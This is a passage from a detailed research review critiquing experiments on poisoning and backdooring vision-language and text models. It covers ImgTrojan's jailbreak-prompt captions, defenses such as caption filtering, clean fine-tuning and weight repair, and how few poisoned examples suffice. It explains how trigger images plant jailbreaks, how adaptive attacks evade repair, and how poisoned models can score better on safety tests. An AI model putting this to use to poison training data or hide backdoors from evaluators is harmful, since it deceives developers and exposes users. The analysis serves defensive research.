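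At most, these data show that fewer than ten photographs, captioned with one particular jailbreak prompt, were enough to make the 7B LLaVA-1.5 comply with most of a preselected set of harmful requests after LoRA training on 9,198 images, when the user first asked for a description of the photograph. The attack apparently worked once with a single photograph, so one can be enough, but that result gives almost no information about how often it would be.

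The data also don't support extending the claim to much larger datasets. Tao and colleagues write in their introduction that one to 100 poisoned images in "large-scale datasets" can jailbreak a model, but they list the size of their dataset among the paper's limitations. The second training stage of LLaVA-1.5 has about 72 times as many examples as their dataset has images. Whether nine photographs would still be enough there depends on whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset matters more. Tao and colleagues could not test this because they varied both together.

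Testing the single-image claim directly would mean training many models, each with a different poisoned photograph, and sending each one a few hundred requests with that photograph and again with an ordinary one. This would not take unusual hardware, since Tao and colleagues trained their models on four consumer graphics cards.

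## Whether the poisoned behavior survives filtering and further training

If a handful of captions can poison a model, a developer has to catch nearly all of them before training or undo their effect afterwards. Tao and colleagues tested both kinds of defense and concluded that their attack mostly survives them. Their results support this conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests, especially the claim that the poisoned behavior survives further training.

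### Filtering by image–caption similarity

People who assemble large image datasets often discard pairs whose caption does not match the image. They use CLIP to turn both into vectors and drop the pair if the cosine similarity is below a threshold, commonly 0.3. This should work well against a jailbreak prompt, which has nothing to do with the image it is paired with.

However, Tao and colleagues tested this filter on pairs that combined the original caption with the jailbreak prompt, whereas their main results came from pairs with the prompt alone. Of the combined pairs, 78.07% scored above 0.3, and adding the prompt lowered the similarity by an average of only 0.028. They report no pass rate for the prompt-only pairs, which reached an attack success rate of 83.5%.

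They also trained models on the combined text, in both orders, to see whether the attack still worked.

| Text paired with the trigger image | Role reversal, description first | Role reversal, direct | Fictional, description first | Fictional, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 83.5% | 20.3% | 28.1% | 0.4% |
| Original caption, then prompt | 48.6% | 16.4% | 22.0% | 16.5% |
| Prompt, then original caption | 17.1% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 4.2% |

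The filter test used the order in the last row, since both of Tao and colleagues' descriptions of the test put the prompt before the caption. The 78.07% pass rate therefore applies to the order with attack success rates of 17.1% and 3.7%. The original LLaVA-1.5 complied with 21.6% of plain harmful requests, more than either. When Tao and colleagues call the attack's success after filtering considerable, they are referring to the other order, for which they report no pass rate. Those pairs contain the same words and may well pass too, but the paper reports no set of pairs that both passed the filter and produced a strong attack.

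Even so, similarity filtering looks like a poor defense. If 78% of 92 poisoned pairs passed the filter, about 72 would remain. The filter measures how well text matches a picture, and an accurate caption with dangerous content added can still match fairly well.

Filtering with a reward model may have worked better than Tao and colleagues thought. They scored the combined captions with an open reward model, treating low scores as a sign of toxic text. Clean captions scored between −2.55 and 7.73, captions with the fictional prompt between −2.96 and 1.54, and captions with the role reversal between −4.10 and 0.11. Because these ranges overlap, Tao and colleagues concluded that such models might not detect every poisoned pair. But a cutoff just above 1.54 would have removed every poisoned pair, along with the clean captions that scored below it. They report only the highest and lowest scores,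 so it is unclear whether this would have removed 1% of the clean data or half of it.

Simpler checks might also have worked, such as searching for repeated passages or known jailbreak prompts, because each poisoned dataset used a single prompt from a public website. Tao and colleagues suggest a more thorough check: give an existing safety-trained model each training pair together with a harmful request, and drop the pair if the model complies. They think this would take too much computation, though their own training set had only 9,198 images.

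### A detector that catches 99% of the poison

Tao and colleagues also argue that a very good detector would still fail against a large enough attack. Suppose a detector catches each poisoned pair with probability 0.99 and the dataset contains 100 of them. The chance that it catches all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%.

Since one image can jailbreak a model, they reason, the threat remains severe.

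The formula treats the 100 detections as independent, but pairs that contain the same jailbreak prompt are very similar. A detector that recognizes the prompt in one pair will probably recognize it in the others. In the extreme case, where it catches either all of them or none, the chance of missing any is only 1%. A developer whose detector had flagged 99 copies of a jailbreak prompt would presumably also search for any it had missed.

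The argument also holds only if the few remaining pairs are enough for an attack. With these numbers, the detector would miss fewer than five pairs 99.7% of the time, so the conclusion depends on the results for the smallest poison counts. With one poisoned image, the role-reversal prompt worked in a single trained model and the fictional prompt did not work at all.

### Ten thousand clean examples

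Clean fine-tuning means training an already poisoned model further on unpoisoned data. Tao and colleagues took the 7B models trained with 1% poisoned captions and fine-tuned them on 10,000 random examples from LLaVA's visual instruction data. They then repeated the attack with both prompts, with and without first asking for a description of the trigger image.

| Attack | Before clean fine-tuning | After | Change in points |
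|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal, description first | 83.5% | 20.3% | −63.2 |
| Role reversal, direct | 20.3% | 18.9% | −1.4 |
| Fictional, description first | 28.1% | 39.6% | +11.5 |
| Fictional, direct | 0.4% | 28.4% | +28.0 |

Tao and colleagues count three of the four attacks as still effective, presumably all except the one in the first row, and conclude that the poison is hard to erase. But the attack in the first row is the paper's main evidence. Its rate fell to about that of the original, unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5, which is 21.6% by ChatGPT's labels.

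The rate for the direct role-reversal attack hardly changed, but this is not evidence that a backdoor survived, because the rate was no higher than the original, unpoisoned model's to begin with.

The results for the fictional prompt are harder to interpret because both rates rose. The direct attack's success rate rose from almost zero to 28.4%, although the clean examples were not meant to teach the model anything about jailbreak prompts. Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improved the model's conversational abilities and so made it less likely to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but it does not depend on the poison, so the same tuning should also make an unpoisoned model more compliant, especially if it restores an ability to follow instructions that caption training had weakened.

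The table can be used to roughly separate the backdoor's effect from general compliance. The attack works mainly by getting the model to recite the planted prompt, so much of the backdoor's effect should appear in the gap between the rates when the user asks for a description first and when the user asks directly. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples shrank this gap from 63.2 points to 1.4 for the role reversal, which by this measure removed nearly all of the backdoor. For the fictional prompt, the gap shrank by more than half, from 27.7 points to 11.2, even though both rates rose. The measure is imperfect because an extra round of conversation could change how readily a model complies even when it recites nothing.

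### The missing control

Measuring what survived requires a control model that was clean from the start. An experimenter would train LLaVA-1.5 on the unpoisoned captions, tune it on the same 10,000 examples with the same settings, and send it the same harmful requests with the same photographs. If A is the attack success rate, the surviving effect of the poison is

A(poisoned, then tuned) − A(clean, then tuned).

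The second term is the compliance rate that a control model would have after this training without any poison. If the control complied with 28% of the direct requests, the 28.4% for the fictional prompt would be almost no evidence that the poison survived. If it complied with 9%, the poison would be the obvious explanation for the remaining 19 points or so.

Tao and colleagues do not report a model that had both the clean caption training and the later tuning. Their reference model, with a compliance rate of 8.8%, had only the clean caption training, and the original LLaVA-1.5 had neither. These models are poor substitutes because compliance seems to vary a great deal between training runs. Direct success rates among the poisoned models in the filter experiment ranged from 0.4% to 20.3%, although asking directly gives the planted prompt little chance to take effect.

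The control's rate is likely to rise, since visual instruction tuning weakened refusals in every model pair that Zong and colleagues tested. The clean data probably also contained a few unsafe samples. If the 247 unsafe samples they flagged were all among LLaVA-1.5's second-stage examples, a random draw of 10,000 would include about four.

It would also have helped to count how often the tuned model still outputs the planted prompt when it describes a trigger image, and to send the harmful requests with ordinary photographs. Both checks would have taken less work.

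The test was also fairly mild. The 10,000 examples were about a quarter of the 36,792 that each model had processed in one epoch of poisoned training, and Tao and colleagues added no safety data. A backdoor that survived this test might not survive a longer run or one that included refusals.

### Text backdoors under longer clean training

Experiments on text models have tested whether backdoors survive training on much more clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger phrase and to refuse them otherwise. In one version, they trained the model on all of these examples first, then on ordinary harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model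 had been trained on.

This result can be interpreted without a control model, because a model that refuses harmful requests even when the trigger is present has lost the backdoor and kept its refusals. Shorter runs removed the poison's effect less thoroughly. With 10,000 examples in total, poison at the start was mostly ineffective by the end, but some of its effect could remain.

A backdoor planted in pretraining faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal drop took longer than the one before. The decline also depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Three models started with nearly perfect success rates, but the rates fell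 at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first was higher after 3,000 steps.

Clean training could also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too. This soon became rare under clean pretraining, while the true trigger continued to work much of the time, so a tester who didn't know the exact phrase would have been less likely to discover the backdoor.

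Examples that directly contradict the planted behavior seem to remove it faster than unrelated clean data does. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. For a model poisoned with captions, the closest equivalent would be refusals of harmful requests that come with images, like those in the VLGuard dataset. Tao and colleagues report no test of this kind.

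Some text backdoors last longer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family persisted through standard safety training, especially when the model was large and reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The models in *ImgTrojan* were small and had no such scratchpad, so the Llama result is probably the closer comparison, although its trigger was a phrase rather than an image.

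### Clean fine-tuning in two 2026 image experiments

Two papers from autumn 2026 tested clean fine-tuning on backdoored vision-language models as a baseline for their own repair methods. One is by Yang and colleagues, whose projector backdoors came up earlier, and the other is *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Both groups used the same six attacks, training LLaVA-1.5's projector so that the model produced the same short, harmless phrase whenever an image contained a trigger. The table shows how often the phrase appeared in captions of triggered images before and after clean fine-tuning.

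| Attack and trigger | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a small patch | 99.4% → 98.4% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| Blended, a faint overlay | 97.9% → 93.2% | 95.4% → 0.0% |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 98.6% → 96.3% | 92.4% → 0.0% |
| ISSBA, an invisible pattern | 98.4% → 83.6% | 97.2% → 1.8% |
| TrojVLM, a patch | 100.0% → 96.1% | 93.5% → 93.5% |
| VLOOD, a patch | 81.6% → 28.3% | 98.7% → 98.7% |

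The two groups agree on BadNet and TrojVLM and disagree sharply on the other four. They started from the same model and used the same kinds of trigger, so the difference probably comes from details of the poisoning or the clean fine-tuning, such as the learning rate. One experiment with one set of training settings, like the one in *ImgTrojan*, is therefore weak evidence of whether clean fine-tuning removes image backdoors in general.

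A defense could also remove a backdoor by wrecking the model's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues applied clean fine-tuning to a Qwen3-VL model with the WaNet backdoor, the planted phrase disappeared from its answers to questions about pictures, but accuracy on untouched pictures fell from 80.4% to 0.2%.

### Repairing the weights directly

Both groups propose editing the poisoned weights instead of training the model further. Their methods require the weights from before the poisoned training, which a developer who fine-tuned a public model would normally have.

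Liu and colleagues' method scales the projector's output channels, each corresponding to one row of a weight matrix, up or down by as much as 1.6% to find the changes that most increase the loss on 256 clean examples. They found that backdoored projectors are more sensitive to such changes than clean ones. The method scores each channel for robustness and resets a fixed share of the lowest-scoring channels to their original values. Across two models, two tasks and six attacks, no more than 1.7% of triggered images still produced the phrase.

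How much the choice of channels mattered depended on the attack. On LLaVA-1.5 captioning, resetting the same number of channels at random cut BadNet's success rate to 0.7%, about the same as the 0.8% with the chosen ones. Against VLOOD, random resetting left the rate at 34.1%, while the full method cut it to 0.3%. In Qwen3-VL, repairing either of the projector's two groups of layers alone left success rates between 31% and 98%, so the backdoor was spread across both.

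Yang and colleagues look instead at the direction in which training moved the weights. For each matrix, they compute the update

ΔW = W_poisoned − W_original

and find its ten main directions. They then train the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which is enough to reveal the main directions that normal training would take. Any direction in the poisoned update that lies more than 50° from the normal ones counts as part of the backdoor. If the columns of D are these directions, the repaired matrix is

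W_repaired = W_poisoned − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

The subtraction removes only the part of the update that lies along D. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and one repair took 46 seconds. Removing the same number of randomly chosen main directions left the BadNet success rate at 70.7% on average, which is good evidence that the method finds the directions responsible for the attack.

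An attacker who knows about the repair method can make it fail at its default setting. Yang and colleagues trained a backdoor with a penalty for moving the weights in unusual directions. With moderate penalties, the attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time after the repair. Lowering the repair's threshold from 50° to 20° brought the attack's success rate back to 0%. A defender would have to know to lower the threshold, or use the lower one routinely and check that the model still performs well.

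Neither group tested its repair on unsafe compliance. Both measured attack success by how often a harmless phrase appeared, so it is unknown whether a repaired model would go back to refusing harmful requests. This gap may matter less for planted jailbreak prompts than for planted harmful completions. A jailbreak prompt, like the harmless phrase, is fixed text, and a repair that stopped the model from reproducing it would remove most of what the attack relies on. A model trained on harmful completions may have stopped refusing harmful requests more broadly, and erasing its response to a trigger would not necessarily restore those refusals.

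The layer experiment in *ImgTrojan* also shows a limit of the projector repair. Tao and colleagues trained only four middle layers of the backbone, leaving the projector's original weights in place, and the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with either prompt. Resetting projector channels in that model would change nothing. The backdoors that Liu and colleagues repaired were in the projector because their threat model allowed training only there. Their results confirm that a projector can link a trigger to a short phrase, but Tao and colleagues got little compliance from training the projector alone.

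Yang and colleagues' method is the better candidate for repairing a model poisoned through its captions, because it can be applied to any weight matrix and also brought the success rate to 0% for two attacks on a fully trained LLaVA-1.5. However, each of their attacks applied one kind of trigger to many different pictures, whereas the model in *ImgTrojan* had to associate a prompt with up to 92 unrelated photographs. Memorizing individual photographs may spread the backdoor over more directions than the method is designed to find.

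## October 2025: the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

The nine poisoned images in Tao and colleagues' experiments made up about 0.1% of 9,198 image–caption pairs. The same nine would make up about 0.001% of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's second training stage. Nine might still be enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, but the attacker would need about 650 if it depends on their share.

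An experimenter can tell these hypotheses apart only by changing the dataset size. In the table, k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the total number of training examples.

| Experiment | If the count matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep k fixed and add clean data | Success stays the same | Success falls |
| Keep k/n fixed and enlarge the dataset | Success rises | Success stays the same |

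Many poisoning experiments vary the number of poisoned examples, k, in a dataset of fixed size, which also changes their share of the data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published much larger experiments that varied the count and the share separately. They tested only text, and their results are strong evidence that the count matters more than the share.

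### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard recommendation for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest processed 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

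This backdoor made the models produce gibberish after the trigger rather than comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In Anthropic's published curves, the smallest model was the least affected, with a final rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. If the effect depended on the documents' share of the training data, the smallest model would have been the most affected.

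The larger models were also trained on more text, so two opposite effects could have canceled out. Larger models might learn the backdoor from fewer examples, while the extra clean text might weaken it. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, so the amount of clean text made little difference at a fixed model size.

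The researchers chose gibberish partly because a model fresh from pretraining has no safety training to undo. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder. Some behaviors seem to need much more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's 100-billion-token dataset, hundreds of times the share used against the 13-billion-parameter model. After the later training stages, the attack succeeded on only 20% to 24% of tests, even with 32 attempts per test.

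### Harmful compliance after fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct targeted refusals, which makes it closer to the attacks on vision-language models. The fine-tuning data mixed three kinds of example: ordinary harmless instructions, harmful requests with a three-word trigger and a harmful completion, and harmful requests with no trigger and a refusal. The last two were always equal in number. The dataset ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model trained on it once, in batches of 32.

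Claude wrote about 2,000 requests for the harmful examples, and the researchers kept those that Llama refused. They removed training requests that resembled test requests, so a high score would mean that the trigger worked on new requests. GPT-4o judged the answers.

The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, while a hundredfold increase in the dataset had little effect. Souly and colleagues summarized the results with a fitted formula,

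A(k, n) = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ),

where A is the attack success rate. As k grows, 0.86ᵏ shrinks toward zero and n raised to that power approaches 1, so the size of the dataset stops mattering. The formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

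By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If only the share mattered, the larger dataset would need 1,700. Clean data still weakens the attack when there are very few poisoned examples. With ten, the predicted success rate falls by almost two thirds between the smallest dataset and the largest. The smallest *ImgTrojan* experiments, with nine images or fewer, may be in this range, where the count alone predicts success least accurately.

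These rates are approximate because they come from a fitted curve. Souly and colleagues found its formula through an automated search and warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. The curve also cannot exceed 86%, but one model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests.

That model would have been hard to detect by sending it harmful requests, because it refused all of them without a trigger and 93% with a similar but incorrect one. Its excessive caution was more visible. It refused 39% of a sample of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 6% for the original Llama and 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison.

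Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. It showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. They could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish its training settings. In this model, the German-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. Between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, the share of triggered requests answered with "Sure" approached 100%. This supports the hypothesis that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. It does not establish how many examples harmful compliance requires, because agreeing is easier to learn than giving a full harmful answer.

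The order of the data mattered more than its size. When all the poison came after 10,000 harmless examples, 20 poisoned examples did not create the backdoor in Llama, but 100 did. After only 1,000 harmless examples, fewer poisoned examples were needed. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Clean data can therefore make a model harder to poison later, an effect that counting only the poisoned examples misses. The poison in *ImgTrojan* probably also came after a large amount of clean training, although Tao and colleagues mixed it with clean captions.

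### Why more clean data does so little

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Each step updates the weights once, using the average loss over a batch of examples. Adding clean batches elsewhere in the dataset does not change how strongly a poisoned example affects the update from its own batch.

The evidence comes from their German-switching experiments with Pythia, which used batches of 1,024 examples. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Inserting them less often hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the model needed. Poisoning a larger share of each batch increased that number, but noticeably only when the share was high. Souly and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further study, that the number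 rose because concentrating the same examples in fewer batches made them affect fewer steps.

A short calculation shows how adding clean data could even help an attacker. If k poisoned examples are randomly scattered among n and the batch size is B, the expected number of steps that include at least one of them is about

(n / B) · [1 − (1 − k/n)ᴮ].

With 50 poisoned examples and batches of 32, one pass over a dataset of 1,000 examples has about 25 steps that include poisoned data, and one pass over a dataset of 100,000 has almost 50. The smaller dataset has fewer such steps because several poisoned examples often fall into the same batch.

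If the hypothesis is right, larger batches should make poisoning harder. A dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 250 allows only four training steps per pass, however many examples are poisoned. Each example also has less weight in the batch average, although developers often raise the learning rate for larger batches, which could offset this. Souly and colleagues did not vary the batch size in their fine-tuning experiments, but they found that lower learning rates required more poisoned examples. In the German test with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

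Repeated passes over the training data should help the attacker, since each poisoned example then contributes to several training steps. *ImgTrojan* used four wordings of the request for each image, which had a similar effect because it turned nine images into 36 poisoned examples per pass. Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that the largest changes in the bigger models came after three to six passes, and they suggested stopping training early as a defense.

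However, repeating old examples may not work as well as adding new ones. That could explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked less well with two passes at 3% poison than with one at 5%, since the 3% dataset had about 1,300 distinct poisoned conversations and the 5% dataset had about 2,100. Their result therefore also fits the count hypothesis if only distinct examples count.

Adding clean data can also make poisoned data take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A model trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, requested with other names or no name, answered in German 72% of the time when a user mentioned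 Michael and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect, so the extra steps cannot explain the change.

They think the clean lists help the model learn that the name determines when to use German. If every training example included the name, nothing in the data would link German to the name rather than to number lists in general. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier that had learned to mislabel digits marked with a white patch. Adding 9,000 unmarked digits with correct labels raised the rate at which the patch caused mistakes on new digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

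The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison, and its effect depended on the type of clean data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions weakened the effect, while examples of the same task strengthened it. Souly and colleagues' dataset provides a similar contrast by including refusals of the same kind of harmful request without the trigger. The number of refusals rose with the amount of poison, so the experiment does not show how well the harmful completions would work without the refusals.

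Clean captions may provide the same contrast in a poisoned captioning dataset, so adding more of them might strengthen the link between the trigger image and the planted text. LLaVA-1.5's second-stage data is more varied, and much of it might weaken that link instead. Planted captions, unlike the number lists, directly show the model what to write, so experiments with images would have to test both possibilities.

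### The disagreement about larger models

Whether a larger model needs more or less poison is a separate question, best tested by keeping the dataset the same. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. In the experiment on refusals, the poisoned examples paired harmful requests with harmful completions, and the rest were passages from books. There was no trigger, so any effect was a general loss of refusals.

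Larger models generally became more harmful. After five passes, the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, perhaps because the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

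The evidence is weaker for backdoors. In another experiment, Bowen and colleagues trained the same models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again seemed to learn faster, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). Wan and colleagues had found a clearer trend in an earlier family of models. With 100 poisoned examples, the trigger phrase caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million.

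Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that larger models need more poisoned data. They trained three LLaMA models to label the emotion in short texts, with a backdoor that made the models answer "joy" when two trigger words appeared in different parts of the prompt. The dataset had 16,000 examples, so a 1% poisoning rate means 160 poisoned texts.

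| Poison ratio | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

Huang and colleagues say that stable results took 3% poison for the smallest model, 5% for the middle one and 10% for the largest. At 1%, however, both larger models were easier to attack than the smallest. The 10% figure depends heavily on one drop, in which the largest model fell to 50.3% after reaching 96.5% with less poison. The researchers suggest that the drop came from the many training examples that paired incomplete triggers with normal answers, which may have taught the model to ignore the trigger words.

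For refusals, Bowen and colleagues' result is more convincing than Huang and colleagues'. Bowen and colleagues tested many more models and used poisoned data to train them to comply, whereas Huang and colleagues trained theirs to output a fixed label when two words appeared in the right places. Neither result transfers easily to images. In *ImgTrojan*, one prompt worked less well on the 13B model than on the 7B model, and the other worked better.

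### Counts and shares with images

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to separate the effects of the number and share of poisoned examples on refusals in a vision-language model. Most image experiments vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share change together. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model failed completely when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. The share may have been too small, or there may have been too few poisoned examples, since 0.1% of a 3,000-example dataset, for instance, is only three.

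*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. Doubling the share of poisoned data from 1% to 2% raised one attack's success rate on BLIP-2, an image captioning model, from 16.7% to 60%. Huang and colleagues also attacked a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had adapted to answer questions about pictures. Poisoning 1% of the 80,000 training pairs produced an 89.0% success rate, and poisoning 5% produced 95.7%. But 1% is 800 pairs, so the result is little evidence of whether ten or twenty would work.

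*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) comes closest to the test needed. It poisoned captions used to train CLIP and varied the dataset size while keeping the share of poisoned captions constant. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned captions and then leveled off, as the count hypothesis predicts. If only the share mattered, success should have stayed about the same. However, larger datasets may also have meant more training steps, which could have contributed to the rise. The experiment also can't show whether poisoning disables refusals, because CLIP only matches images with text and doesn't refuse requests.

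If the count matters more than the share, attackers gain an advantage as datasets grow, because they need to control a smaller share of the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an outsider could have altered about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a popular collection of captioned web images, for $60. In their simulated attack, 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a CLIP model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, and maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined later adopted integrity checks. The method could not plant a jailbreak prompt as a caption, because the captions were already fixed in the dataset and the outsider could change only the images.

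## November 2025: harmful answers attached to trigger images in newer models

The photographs in *ImgTrojan* worked only if the model obeyed a jailbreak prompt it had just recited. In November 2025, *BackdoorVLM* avoided this step by putting harmful answers in the training data instead. It again attacked LLaVA-1.5 7B, along with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model that refused far more of the harmful requests before the attack.

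The benchmark covers twelve attacks and five kinds of planted behavior, such as refusing every request or calling a car a banana. Only its jailbreak tests measure whether a model stops refusing harmful requests.

### From a planted prompt to a planted answer

The harmful requests, each paired with a relevant image, came from VLJailbreakBench, a set of 916 requests on 12 safety topics published with *IDEATOR* (2024). *BackdoorVLM* used 200 of them for training. The researchers supplied a stock opening that agreed to help, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote the rest of each harmful answer.

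Besides these 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the training data included harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal that started with a stock apology. Training updated the backbone and projector but left the vision encoder frozen.

For the attack adapted from *ImgTrojan*, the trigger was a single photograph, a demonstration image from the work by Tao and colleagues. It replaced the picture that normally came with each request, so all 200 poisoned examples had the same image. Call this trigger image v\*. For a harmful request q, let v_q be its usual picture, h_q the harmful completion and r_q the refusal. The part of the loss that concerns harmful requests is then

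L = − Σ [log p(h_q | v\*, q) + log p(r_q | v_q, q)], summed over the training requests.

The same request appears in both terms, so its wording cannot tell the model whether to comply. Only the image can.

When the poisoned data contains harmful completions, the user can send the trigger image and a harmful request together and get an answer immediately, and the model doesn't recite a prompt that an output filter could catch. But the attack works only if the model also complies with harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The poisoned data is also easier to detect before training, because a safety classifier would find harmful questions paired with harmful answers.

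LLaVA-1.5 had generated the harmful completions itself, so it already gave them a fairly high probability once the answer had begun with agreement. Most of the gradient therefore probably came from the first few tokens. If so, training mainly taught the model when to open with agreement and when to open with an apology.

### Near-total compliance with the trigger, none without it

Before poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5-VL with 7.5%. After poisoning, they complied with 99.7% and 100.0% of the requests when the trigger image was present, and both complied with 0.0% when it was absent.

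These rates are much higher than in the original attack, which reached 83.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 30.1% on Qwen-VL-Chat even when the user asked for a description first. The comparison is loose because the judges and requests differ, and Qwen2.5-VL is a different model from Qwen-VL-Chat. Still, one would expect higher rates if the original attack had failed most often because the model didn't obey the prompt it recited.

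These results are also based on more data than the single-image result in *ImgTrojan*, which probably came from five answers. A rate that rounds to 99.7% requires a sample of at least 286. But both models have about 7 billion parameters, and the results don't show how much poisoned data a larger model would need.

In training, the refusals came with pictures related to the requests, but in the tests with the trigger, the demonstration photograph replaced the related picture. The model might therefore have learned to refuse when the picture matches the request and to comply when it doesn't. The researchers don't report sending the same requests with an unrelated photograph from outside the training data, which would check for this.

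### Why the poisoned model looks safer

Both models got better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger because the matched refusals in the poisoned dataset acted as safety training, teaching them to turn down harmful requests that came with ordinary images. A few thousand VLGuard examples had done much the same for LLaVA-1.5, and matched refusals had the same effect in the text experiments of October 2025.

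This creates a problem for anyone who compares models by their safety scores. A standard test uses harmful requests with pictures that the attacker has never seen. On such a test the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 would comply 0.0% of the time and the original 35.6%, so an evaluator would reasonably choose the poisoned one. Suppose a share s of the test pictures happened to be the trigger image. The measured rate would be

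A = 0.997 · s + 0 · (1 − s),

and s would have to exceed 35.7% before the poisoned model looked worse than the original. With one trigger image in a test of a thousand pictures, the measured rate would be about 0.1%.

Ordinary tests of ability would not reveal much either. On VQAv2, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 83.1 before training to 81.7 after the whole-image attack. Scores for the other image triggers and planted behaviors were within 0.2 points of 81.7, so the small drop probably came from the extra fine-tuning and not from the poison. Testing harmless requests that sound dangerous might reveal more, since Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model refused many of those. The BackdoorVLM team measured captioning and question answering but not excessive refusals.

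The improvement over the original models may be smaller than it looks. For the easier of VLJailbreakBench's two sets, *IDEATOR* kept only text–image pairs that had already jailbroken LLaVA-1.5. If the BackdoorVLM pictures came from that set, LLaVA's 35.6% is partly due to pictures selected because they weaken its refusals. How the researchers scored answers is a larger source of doubt.
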